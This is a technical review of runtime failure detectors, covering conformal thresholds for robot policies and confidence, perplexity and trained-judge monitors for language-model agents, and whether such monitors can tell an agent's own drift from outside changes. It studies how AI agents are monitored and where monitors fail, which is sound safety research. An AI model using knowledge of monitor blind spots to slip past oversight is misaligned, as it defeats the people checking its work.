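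### A threshold that covers the whole run

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold from examples without assuming that scores follow any particular distribution. Suppose a robot has completed 99 successful runs, and we record the highest score in each. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the score with rank

⌈(99 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 95

counting from the smallest. If the next successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which happens 5% of the time. The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 runs is equally probable.

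We use the highest score in each run because every step is another chance for a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate at each of 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Neighbouring steps usually have similar scores, which lowers this figure, but a threshold calibrated on individual steps still doesn't guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate for the whole run.

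*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of threshold in a detector called FIPER. Thresholds that covered the whole run flagged 13% to 16% of successful runs and detected 59% to 72% of failures. Step-by-step thresholds flagged 35% of successful runs and detected 91% of failures. Even the whole-run thresholds produced more false alarms than their average target of 5.5%. One likely reason is that most test runs took place in altered scenes, where the guarantee does not apply.

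Small calibration sets weaken the guarantee. With N runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the rule can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), so a 5% rate needs at least 19 runs. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score among them. The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets that might have been drawn. With 19 runs, the true false-alarm rate has a 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, chance of being above 10%.

### FAIL-Detect

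Xu, Nguyen and colleagues built their detector, FAIL-Detect, without any examples of failure:

1. Train a policy on human demonstrations of a task.
2. Train a score on the same demonstrations, all of which succeeded.
3. Run the policy, keep the successful runs, and divide them into two groups.
4. From the first group, compute the average score μₜ at each time t and a scale sₜ, which can be larger at times when successful runs vary more.
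5. For each run in the second group, find its greatest excess over the average, D = maxₜ (scoreₜ − μₜ)/sₜ.
6. Choose h so that 95% of the D values are no greater than h.
7. In use, raise an alarm whenever scoreₜ is above μₜ + h·sₜ.

The paper's appendix reverses the subtraction in step 5, apparently by mistake, since only unusually high scores should raise an alarm. The threshold can rise at moments when successful runs normally score high, such as when the gripper closes, but it still covers the whole run because D is a maximum over all the steps.

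The simulated tasks were to put a square nut on a rod, move a can, assemble a frame with a hanging tool, and pass a hammer between two arms. Physical robots folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. For comparison, Xu and colleagues tested PCA-kmeans and an earlier detector called STAC. At each step, STAC samples 256 possible action sequences and checks whether they agree with those it sampled at the previous step.

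The researchers mainly report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The best-performing score on each task had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a user would have to choose a score before knowing which would do best. The most consistent score was logpZO, which ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation. STAC did so in nine and PCA-kmeans in three.

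STAC was also slow. On the nut task in its normal scene, successful runs took 151 steps on average, but STAC's alarms came at step 352. With a threshold that varied over the run, they came at step 119. Römer, Kobras and colleagues explain that STAC adds up its scores over the whole run, so it detects failures largely because failed runs last longer. These times are counted from the start of the run, so they don't show how long after the failure the alarm came.

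In the examples Xu and colleagues illustrate, logpZO rose sharply when something visibly went wrong, such as the nut slipping from the gripper. An alarm at that moment is useful for stopping a robot, but it doesn't show that the score rises earlier, while the policy is drifting towards the slip. The false-alarm guarantee is also doubtful on the physical robots, because in five of the eight hardware settings the second group had only 12 to 18 runs, too few to guarantee a 5% rate.

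### Failures in normal and altered scenes

Xu and colleagues also tested every task in an altered scene. In simulation, they raised one camera by 10 cm partway through the run. On the physical robots, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white cleaning towel with a green one.

A failure in the normal scene is self-induced if we take the human demonstrator as the reference policy. In the altered scene, some failures are self-induced and others result from the change to the scene. On the frame-assembly task, one policy failed in 23% of runs in the normal scene and 47% after the camera moved, so about half of the failures in the altered scene would probably have happened without the camera move.

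FAIL-Detect reports accuracy separately for the normal and altered scenes, but these results don't show whether failures scored higher in one than in the other. Altering the scene most clearly affected successful runs. With thresholds from the normal scene, some detectors on the physical robots flagged nearly every success in the altered scene as a failure. Recalibrating on successes from the altered scene helped, but a developer can do this only after learning of the change.

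Römer, Kobras and colleagues sorted runs into four groups by whether the scene was normal or altered and whether the run succeeded, then compared two scores across the groups. The scores were random network distillation on the policy's features and the entropy of the policy's actions, which is high when repeated samples from the policy scatter widely. On average, both scores were clearly higher for failures in normal scenes than for successes in altered ones. Their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only when both scores are high. When one high score was enough to raise an alarm, the step-by-step thresholds detected every failure but also flagged 95% of successes.

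The time at which novelty appears is a poor guide to its cause, as one of the researchers' alterations shows. The robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape, and in some runs the researchers first twisted the rope about its own axis. The twist was not visible in the first image. The rope sprang back only after the robot had put one end down, so the robot's own action revealed a change that the researchers had made.

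Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, tested five detectors in unaltered and altered scenes. The unaltered scene is Push-T, in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The altered scenes come from LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, layout or other features of simulated household tasks. In each pair of figures, the first is the share of failures detected and the second is the share of successes wrongly flagged.

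| Detector | Push-T, normal scenes | LIBERO-Plus, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 19%, 13% | 99%, 63% |
| Random network distillation | 15%, 14% | 99%, 65% |
| STAC | 13%, 3% | 65%, 25% |
| Action entropy | 23%, 14% | 75%, 25% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38%, 11% | 92%, 34% |

In the normal scenes, random network distillation flagged failures hardly more often than successes, and logpZO did little better. In the altered scenes, both flagged almost every failure but also most successes. We would expect this pattern if the scores respond mainly to the scene's appearance. However, the comparison between Push-T and LIBERO-Plus is not controlled, because Push-T used a small policy trained from scratch and LIBERO-Plus used much larger pretrained models.

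Ensemble disagreement had the highest balanced accuracy in both settings. Two versions of a policy can choose the same action in a strange-looking room if what makes it look strange doesn't matter to the task. The method needs a second trained policy, and on one model it increased the time to choose actions by about half.

### Windows of observations and actions in surgery

An image can look normal even when the change that led to it is abnormal. For example, a needle lying on tissue is normal, unless the robot has just lifted the gripper that was holding it. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores short windows. Its model receives four images and the next four commands, and learns from successful demonstrations what the camera should show after those commands. The score measures how poorly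 the actual image fits the model, using the same kind of conversion to noise as logpZO.

The tests covered two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and two tasks with a physical surgical robot, pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt. For each task, the detector's threshold was the highest score in 19 successful runs by the policy.

With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of 320 failures and flagged 2 of 80 successes. At the same false-alarm rate, logpZO caught 61.9%. Without the commands, the new detector caught 83.4%. With a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace, it caught 46.2%. Wrist-camera alarms came on average 0.98 seconds after the point annotators marked as the start of the failure.

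Of the 320 failures, 90 occurred naturally in an unmodified setup. The researchers caused the other 230, for example by forcing the gripper open, moving the tissue or adding simulated blood to the image. Using the wrist camera, the detector caught 87.8% of the natural failures and 98.7% of the induced ones. Using the fixed camera, it caught 20.0% of the natural failures and 56.5% of the induced ones.

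The two sets contain different kinds of failure, so this result may not show that self-induced failures are harder to detect. In the combined wrist-camera results, the detector caught 97% of grasping failures in both sets (58 of 60 natural and 29 of 30 induced). Most of the natural failures it missed were misalignments, such as a ring held slightly to one side of the post, and it caught 21 of 30 of those. With the wrist camera, detection seems to have depended more on how a failure looked than on whether it was natural or induced.

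Disagreement among three policies showed the opposite pattern. Adding up the published counts shows that it detected 48 of the 90 natural failures (53%) and 55 of the 230 induced ones (24%). When a policy fails on its own, it may often be in a state where its training data left the right action unclear, so the policies disagree. An outside fault can leave them confidently agreeing on the wrong action, and the ensemble detected none of the ten cases in which the camera froze. However, two kinds of needle-grasping failure accounted for 36 of the 48 natural failures detected, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

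Huang and colleagues also warn that their score may weaken once the preceding images are abnormal, because it compares each image with those just before it. This could be a serious weakness when self-induced shift is gradual, since the score may never cross the threshold if each window is slightly worse than the last but still a plausible continuation of it.

### Anomalies that are not failures

Rolland and colleagues designed their detector, FIDeL, around the difference between anomalies and failures. An anomaly departs from what the detector has learned to treat as normal, while a failure stops the robot from completing its task. For example, a fly on the table is an anomaly but rarely a failure.

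FIDeL divides each image from the expert demonstrations into patches and stores the average and spread of each patch's features at every moment of the task. During a run, it finds the stored moment that best matches the current image, so a robot doesn't trigger an alarm just by working more slowly than the expert. Conformal thresholds vary with the time and the patch. If enough patches exceed their thresholds, FIDeL sends the current image, the matching expert image, a map of the suspicious areas and a description of the task to a vision-language model, which decides whether the anomaly threatens the task.

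The researchers tested FIDeL on BotFails, a new set of recordings of ten household and industrial tasks, and on a soldering task carried out by a trained policy. Before filtering, its score separated anomalous from normal images with an AUROC of 0.705 on BotFails and 0.867 on soldering, compared with 0.652 and 0.826 for logpZO. When the researchers counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal soldering images that FIDeL correctly left unflagged fell by 23 points. The vision-language filter reversed much of this drop but made the system miss a few failures. The complete system flagged 85.8% of failure images and left 74.8% of the others unflagged.

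These percentages are per image, so they are not comparable with the per-run false-alarm rates in the other studies. A detector that flags a quarter of harmless images could interrupt nearly every run. BotFails is also weak evidence about self-induced shift, because a person controlled the robot by hand and no policy could cause drift.

A robot can also fail without an obvious anomaly. For example, Rolland and colleagues note that if a robot presses buttons in the wrong order, each image may look normal. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguishes erratic failures, in which the robot's actions become inconsistent, from failures of progress, in which the robot acts consistently but gets no nearer to its goal. A robot that repeats the same useless push may stay in states that look familiar.

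A monitor can learn to distinguish failure from success directly if it has examples of failure. In one test in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor trained on recorded failures caught 99% of failures, at a median of 10 steps after they began, with 3% false alarms. On a physical robot, where the monitor had at most 14 failures per task to learn from, the AUROC was 0.84, with an uncertainty interval from 0.64 to 1.00.

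### Whose successful runs set the threshold

FAIL-Detect, FIPER and the surgical detector take their thresholds from the policy's own successful runs, while FIDeL uses expert demonstrations. The choice determines how a detector treats harmless variation that the policy creates. Suppose a robot always grips a cup slightly further to the left than the demonstrators did, but still pours without spilling. A detector may flag every run if its threshold is based on the demonstrations. A threshold based on the robot's own successes will be high enough to allow for the grip.

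The conformal guarantee also depends on which runs are used for calibration. Expert demonstrations and the policy's runs come from different sources, so they are not exchangeable even if the environment stays the same. A 5% false-alarm rate calibrated on expert demonstrations applies to new runs by those experts, not to runs by the policy.

A detector calibrated on the policy's own runs can still depend on the expert demonstrations. FAIL-Detect learns its score from them, so the unusual grip gets a high score in every run. Allowing for the grip raises the threshold, which makes other departures harder to detect. FIPER also trains its novelty score on the policy's successful runs, so the grip gets a low score.

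A policy's successful runs can be less unusual than the experts'. Huang and colleagues found that the median of the highest score in each run was 2.2% to 8.4% lower for the policy's successes than for expert demonstrations held back from training. The policy's scores also varied less. A threshold set from the expert demonstrations would therefore probably have been slightly too high and missed more failures. Calibrating on the policy's own runs corrects a threshold that is too high or too low.

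The drawback is that the reference set then includes any deviation that happened to do no harm. If a robot often lets a needle slide a little in its grip and usually completes the task anyway, the detector will treat a small slide as normal, even when it leads to a dropped needle.

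## Detector tests on language-model agents

The robot detectors mostly compare a scene with scenes from successful runs. Researchers who monitor language-model agents have more often tried to predict from an agent's text whether a run will fail. They use how probable the agent's words were, how much confidence it states, or whether another model rates its steps as sensible.

### Signals available during a run

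A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how improbable the chosen tokens were. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A step has a perplexity of 2 if every token in it had probability 0.5, and about 1.1 if every token had probability 0.9. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens, regardless of which one it chose. Both are usually computed on the text that the agent writes, not the text it reads. An agent in a very strange situation will still have low perplexity if its next command is obvious.

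A developer can obtain stated confidence by telling the agent to give a number from 0 to 100 with each step. This works even when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. A developer can also run the same task several times and check whether the answers agree, but eight runs cost eight times as much as one. Most measures of agreement also need finished answers, so they can't give a warning partway through a run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) add in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that repeating a run may be impossible if the agent sends messages or deletes files, because the second run would change the environment again.

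A detector can also embed each step, as Lauffer and colleagues did with whole histories, and then apply novelty scores and conformal thresholds like those in the robot tests. A developer can instead train a second model to judge the agent's steps, which requires examples of good and bad runs.

Researchers developed many of these signals for single questions. Lin and colleagues sort 120 papers by the source of uncertainty, the method and the stage of the agent's work, and give several reasons the signals transfer poorly to agents. Each step depends on the agent's earlier outputs, tools add uncertainty from outside the model, and feedback may come only at the end. Even an accurate estimate of risk doesn't determine whether the agent should pause, undo its work or continue.

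### Why a model's own mistakes can look familiar

Suppose a source writes tokens with probability distribution Q, and a model assigns them probabilities P. The average surprisal, −ln P, is

H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

H(Q) is the entropy of the source, and the KL term is zero if the model matches it. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to justify surprisal as a warning sign. But when a model scores text it sampled itself, Q and P are the same, so the KL term is zero and surprisal reflects only the model's own uncertainty. If the billing agent were certain that dates were month-first, its false note would be as probable as a true one.

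Tool results come from a different source, so a mismatch could appear in them, but Tayebati and colleagues compute surprisal only for what the agent and the user write.

A mistake also makes text that builds on it more probable, as in the contextual-drag experiments. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) points out that once an error is in the history, the agent treats it as true at the next step.

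*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the more direct measurements of how well a run's average perplexity identifies failures, using three research benchmarks. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the AUROC was 0.39, 0.27 and 0.35. These values are below 0.5, so failed runs usually had lower perplexity than successful ones. But the AUROC was above 0.57 on every benchmark for two Qwen models and GLM-4.7, and close to 0.5 for Kimi K2.6. The figures also average over whole runs, so they don't show whether the model assigned high probability to the mistaken steps. DeepSeek's failed runs may have had lower perplexity simply because they contained more repetition.

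### Five models on long research tasks

Li and colleagues tested five models with between 27 billion and one trillion parameters. They used 200 questions from BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searching, 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The agents attempted each question eight times and could search the web and read pages, with at most 80 tool calls. The researchers planted no errors, so a failure is a wrong final answer.

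An agent's last stated confidence separated wrong answers from right ones with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, none had reached 0.70. A statistical classifier that combined the signals did no better than stated confidence alone. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence at different points in a run. The research figures are averages over the three benchmarks, and the command-line figures come from TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks on which the researchers tested three of the models.

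| Model | Research, 20% | Research, 50% | Research, end | Command line, 20% | Command line, 50% | Command line, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.82 | – | – | – |

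Halfway through the research tasks, agents stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Flagging every run with confidence below 90% at that point would catch 96% of the failures. However, only 64% of the flagged runs would fail, barely above the 62% failure rate for all runs.

In the main experiment, the researchers asked how likely the next action was to return useful information, which is a different question from whether the run will succeed. They therefore also tried two prompts about the final answer, using one model on two benchmarks, and found the same pattern.

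Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 95% after it found Francis L. Bartels. The low early figures came from searches that didn't affect the final answer.

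The researchers looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found switches of approach in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch and was 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. The same pattern appeared among easy, medium and hard questions for GLM-4.7, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. But steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, when confidence becomes informative anyway. A comparison of runs with and without a recent switch, at the same distance from the end, would be more convincing.

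Switches were less common on TerminalBench, where half the runs contained one, and confidence midway through a run was more informative. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands change files, so an early mistake is harder to recover from than a fruitless search. If so, confidence would be most informative where an agent's mistakes do lasting damage. But confidence was almost as informative 20% of the way through a run, before much damage could have accumulated, as it was at 50%, so it may mostly reflect how hard the task looked from the start.

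The researchers also compared two uses of the signal. In the first, used by Zhang and colleagues, the agent stops and reflects whenever its stated confidence falls below a threshold. In the second, the agent finishes the task, then restarts it from the beginning if its final confidence is low. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models on all three benchmarks.

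GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and looked for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1.

### Confidence at the moment of a mistake

A wrong final answer doesn't show when the agent went wrong. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) examined individual steps in mathematics problems. Four small open models worked through the problems without tools and, after each step, stated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which could not see these confidence ratings, located the first wrong step in 2,017 solutions. In a check on 100 solutions with known errors, it found the exact step in 85.

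At the first error, average confidence in the solution so far ranged from 95.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 99.9% for Phi-4. Confidence dropped by at least ten points at 8.7% of first errors for Llama-3.1-8B and at no more than 1.6% for the other models.

Theron also measured how well confidence separated steps before the first error from those at or after it. Later steps are more likely to follow an error, so the step number alone had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. Among steps with the same number, confidence in the solution had an AUROC of only 0.500 to 0.561.

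The models did respond to doubt from outside. Theron cut off each faulty solution at its first error, set both confidence figures to either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Doing the same with correct solutions showed the harm a false alarm causes.

| Model | Faulty solutions corrected, 95% → 10% | Correct solutions kept correct, 95% → 10% | Share of alarms that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
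| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 44.6% |

The last column follows from the other two. If doubt adds e points to the success rate on faulty solutions and removes c points on correct ones, it helps overall only when the share of alarms that are right exceeds

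c / (e + c)

For Llama, this is 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. When the models were also prompted to re-examine their work if confidence fell below 50%, Phi-4 corrected 38.5% of its faulty solutions, but Llama's success rate on correct solutions fell by 22.8 points.

Detection was therefore a bigger obstacle than willingness to reconsider, as it was for the FeatureArc agents. The errors arose naturally, so the result is more relevant to real mistakes than a test with planted errors would be. But the models were small and got no feedback from an environment. The larger agents in the research tasks did state lower confidence after many of their failures, at least by the end.

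### Comparison with a step counter

As with STAC on robots, a score can appear to detect failure simply because failed runs last longer. Lin and colleagues therefore compare confidence with a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. They tested agents on HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps, and on ALFWorld's household tasks, with at most 50. The table shows the AUROC for predicting the final outcome, pooled over all steps.

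| Task and model | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, stated confidence beat the step counter, but by too little to rule out chance. On ALFWorld, the counter did much better than stated confidence, and Llama tended to state higher confidence during runs that failed. The product of step confidences came closer to the counter, perhaps partly because multiplying by numbers below one lowers the score at every step. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked its HotpotQA runs better than the counter did, but was overconfident at every step. The researchers present these experiments as a demonstration of how to evaluate detectors and did not include TRACER or any trained judge.

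ALFWorld also has a planner that calculates the shortest remaining route to the goal, so the researchers could identify each action that took the agent further away. Only the agent changes the simulated house, so these departures are self-induced if the planner is the reference policy.

The first such error came, on average, 35% of the way through the episode for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Stated confidence in the action at that step was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama. This appears to be no lower than on an ordinary step, because about 96% of all actions were correct and stated confidence was typically well below that figure. The agents later recovered the lost progress in about 60% of these episodes, but Qwen completed only 10% of them and Llama 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to the steps spent on recovery, though harder tasks may also have produced more errors.

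### Loops and mismatched tool results

Because repeated commands are easy to predict, an agent in a loop can have very low perplexity. TRACER therefore adds other warning signs to surprisal. Its risk score for a step is

r = max(U, αR, βM, γC)

U is the average surprisal of the informative words. R measures repetition by multiplying a message's similarity in meaning to a recent one by the number of words they share. Looking up several customers produces similar messages with different names, so it scores lower than a true loop. M is the difference in meaning between a tool call and its result, C is the difference between the agent's message and the user's reply, and α, β and γ are weights. Taking the maximum keeps one strong signal from being averaged away. The run's score combines the highest step risk with the average risk of the riskiest steps.

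Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER on naturally occurring failures in τ²-bench, in which agents handle airline, retail and telecom requests from a simulated user. Across three models and three domains, TRACER's AUROC ranged from 0.673 to 0.809, higher than that of four other methods in every case. The researchers compared the agent's signals with the user's but did not report how much repetition alone contributed.

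A score based on the maximum also tends to be higher for longer runs, because each extra step is another chance of a high score. The comparison had no baseline that used step count as the score, so run length may account for some of TRACER's lead.

The early-warning figures are harder to interpret. In 97.4% of the failed telecom runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER raised an alarm within the first fifth of the run. The researchers give no matching figure for successful runs, and a detector that raised an alarm at the start of every run would score 100%.

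### Judges trained on planted faults

Natural failures rarely come with a label for the step that caused them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *TrajAD* by inserting faults into successful runs from five domains, including coding and web browsing. They changed one step in each run, usually in the middle. The change could be a reasoning error, a pointless detour or a reason to stop that the agent ignores. Another language model then wrote the rest of the run to be consistent with the fault. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the altered and original runs to detect faulty runs and locate where the fault began.

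F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of faults detected). Averaged over faulty and normal runs, TrajAD's F1 was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. It identified the exact fault in 53.8% of cases, while no untrained model exceeded 9.1%. A version trained without household tasks detected faults in those tasks almost as well as a version trained with them, with an F1 of 83.1% against 83.8%. However, it located only 38.3% of the faults, against 52.5%.

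The planted runs resemble self-induced shift because later steps follow from an earlier mistake. But a language model wrote those steps, including the environment's supposed responses. The normal runs contain no such passages, so the judge could have learned to detect a change of author as well as a fault. Testing on errors that agents made themselves would remove this shortcut.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a detector only on normal runs. A small neural network is trained to compress the sequence of steps into 128 numbers and reconstruct it, and also to match sequences to tasks. The detector flags a sequence as suspicious if the network reconstructs it badly or if it fits the task poorly. To test the detector, Advani used GPT-5 to insert one to three invalid steps into normal runs. F1 was 0.88 on one balanced set and 0.94 on the other.

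Some of the planted steps were obvious. In a request about phone contracts, for example, GPT-5 planted a search for new applications to download. An agent's own mistakes are usually more related to its task. The runs also included commands but not their results, so the detector could not detect when an action had changed the environment unexpectedly.

Two other test sets contained only failures, one from a security benchmark and the other from multi-agent systems. Trajectory Guard detected 86% and 92% of them, respectively, but its false alarm rate can't be measured on these sets because they had no normal runs. Its precision fell on runs of more than ten steps, because 128 numbers are too few to reconstruct a long sequence well. A monitor for long tasks would therefore tend to flag runs as abnormal just because they are long.

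### Distance from normal runs

Advani's baselines are the closest equivalents in these studies to the robot detectors. They average the embeddings of all the steps in a run and measure how unusual the result is compared with normal runs. The three baselines had F1 scores of 0.69, 0.55 and 0.53. Flagging every run as faulty would score 0.63, because 836 of the 1,836 runs were faulty.

Averaging is a likely cause, because if one step in ten is strange, the average moves only a tenth of the way towards it. A shift that begins late in a long run would be diluted in the same way. Lauffer and colleagues found a growing distance between student and expert agents by comparing the history at each turn, but they compared groups of runs and did not test an alarm for individual runs.

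As with robots, failure and novelty can occur separately. An agent may fail a research question because it lacks a fact, without leaving familiar situations. Li and colleagues judged their signals by final outcomes, as did Tayebati and colleagues, while Liu and colleagues and Advani relied mainly on planted faults. An AUROC of 0.85 or an F1 of 0.94 on these tests is therefore not yet evidence that a detector responds to self-induced shift. Such evidence would require runs in which researchers know when the agent's actions took it off the reference policy's path. ALFWorld's planner comes close to providing this information, but Lin and colleagues used it to examine stated confidence, not a measure of distance.

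## Whether a detector can tell self-induced shift from external novelty

A novelty detector could raise an alarm every time an agent goes off course and still not distinguish these cases from changes that someone else made. A single novelty score combines how unusual the agent's actions are with how unusual the world's responses are, so a history with unusual actions and ordinary responses can get the same score as one with ordinary actions and unusual responses.

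### Two sources of novelty in one score

Let h be an agent's history, which consists of a starting input o₀, such as the user's request, then actions a₁ to aₜ and observations o₁ to oₜ. As before, the agent follows policy π in world w, and the reference policy π* acts in the reference world w*. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its elements, each conditional on everything before it. If P is the probability of a history in use and P* its probability under the reference, then

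ln [P(h) / P*(h)] =

ln [w(o₀) / w*(o₀)]

\+ Σₖ ln [π(aₖ | hₖ₋₁) / π*(aₖ | hₖ₋₁)]

\+ Σₖ ln [w(oₖ | hₖ₋₁, aₖ) / w*(oₖ | hₖ₋₁, aₖ)]

where hₖ₋₁ is the history before step k. After the starting term, the first sum covers the agent's actions and the second covers the world's responses, like the two ratios that Wibowo and colleagues quote.

Suppose the billing agent writes that dates are month-first with probability 0.60, while the reference policy would do so with probability 0.02. Everything else is equally likely under both. This includes the failing payroll tests at step 30, which always fail when someone breaks the parser. The score is then ln(0.60/0.02) = ln 30, or about 3.4.

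In a second history, the agent acts as the reference policy would, but colleagues have started editing shared files. The failing tests now have probability 0.90, compared with 0.03 in the reference world, so the score is ln(0.90/0.03), which is also ln 30. A detector that outputs only the total gives both histories the same score, although the agent caused the failure in one and a colleague did in the other.

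Most detectors can't compute this ratio because they model the reference distribution but not P. They score how improbable the input is under the reference, −ln P*(h). The unusual action adds 3.9 to that score and the unusual test result 3.5. The small difference reflects how rare each event is under the reference, and it would reverse if the two probabilities were swapped.

When a monitor watches only one run, departures can also cancel. For example, an action term of 3.4 and an observation term of −3.4 add up to zero. The terms can't cancel on average over many deployment runs, because each term's average is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

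If part of the world is hidden, a change may not appear even in the average. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera shows a mirror image. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the first observation does not reveal the change. The change may become visible only when the agent moves and the image shifts the wrong way.

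### When the present state is identical

Some detectors use only the current state, such as the latest camera image or the files in a repository. In the billing example, the agent's edit and the colleague's edit can leave the same parser and the same failing tests, so such a detector must produce the same output in both cases, regardless of how much training data it had.

A detector that cannot tell the two causes apart can still guess the more common one. If agents were responsible for 80% of the broken parsers in a company, a detector that always blamed the agent would be right 80% of the time. Its AUROC for telling the causes apart would be 0.5, because it gives every case the same score.

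The agent's full history distinguishes the two cases, since only one contains the agent's command to edit the parser. But a summary may omit that command, and a fresh agent would never have seen it. Even a complete transcript may leave out a confounder. For example, a nearly full disk could make the agent's commands fail and, separately, the payroll tests crash. The crashes would follow a run of strange commands that did not cause them. Barboza and colleagues explain that when such a confounder is unobserved, observational data alone can't establish which causal relationships have stayed the same.

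According to Wibowo and colleagues, using interaction data to find the source of an unknown shift is an open problem. Four kinds of additional information could help: a record of who changed what, a model of the reference policy, a model of the world, and the results of an intervention.

### Records of authorship

A version-control system would resolve the case of the identical parsers, because it records who made each change to a file. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, a 2025 paper, argues for a broader record that includes the outside environment, because a machine-learning system both observes and influences that environment. In its example, a company predicts which customers will leave and sends them promotions, which change the behaviour that the system later observes.

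The log records who made a change, which is not always who or what caused it. If a colleague edited the parser only because the agent had broken it, the log would list the colleague. In the mixed case, it would list the agent, even though the damage also required the supplier's new date format.

An edit log also has no entry for a change that the agent should have made but didn't. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) had agents fix series of related bugs, with each fix building on the code left by the previous ones. In one series, the agent edited the two files named in a bug report but left out changes to three others. This omission made a later test fail, even though the agent had fixed the later bug correctly. Among failures of this kind that the researchers could trace to one shared file, omissions were the cause about nine times as often as excessive edits.

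The role labels in an agent's context are also an incomplete record of who wrote what. When an agent opens a file it wrote earlier, the harness labels the contents as tool output. Such labels can affect how a model treats the text. Chen and colleagues found that models rejected a wrong claim more often when it also appeared under an outside label. Asking the agent what it wrote can't replace a log, because Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models only partly distinguish their own earlier turns from text that someone else inserted.

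### Models of the reference policy and the world

A detector with a model of the reference policy could calculate the action terms separately, which would also reveal omissions. For example, an agent that edits the parser immediately has taken an improbable action if a careful programmer would almost certainly check the date format first.

A model of expert behaviour, like a cloned policy, is least reliable after the agent's first mistake. It can also assign a low probability to a harmless difference in method or wording. And if the reference policy would have made the same later edits after reading the false note, those edits contribute nothing to the action terms. The detector would then have to trace an alarm at step 30 back to its cause at step 3.

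A model of the world could estimate the observation terms by predicting what should follow each action. It would assign failing tests a high probability if the agent had just broken the parser, and a low one if the agent had changed nothing. In principle, it could even account for a colleague's hurried repair as a predictable response to the agent's error. Huang and colleagues' surgical-robot detector used a limited form of this idea by evaluating images given the robot's recent commands.

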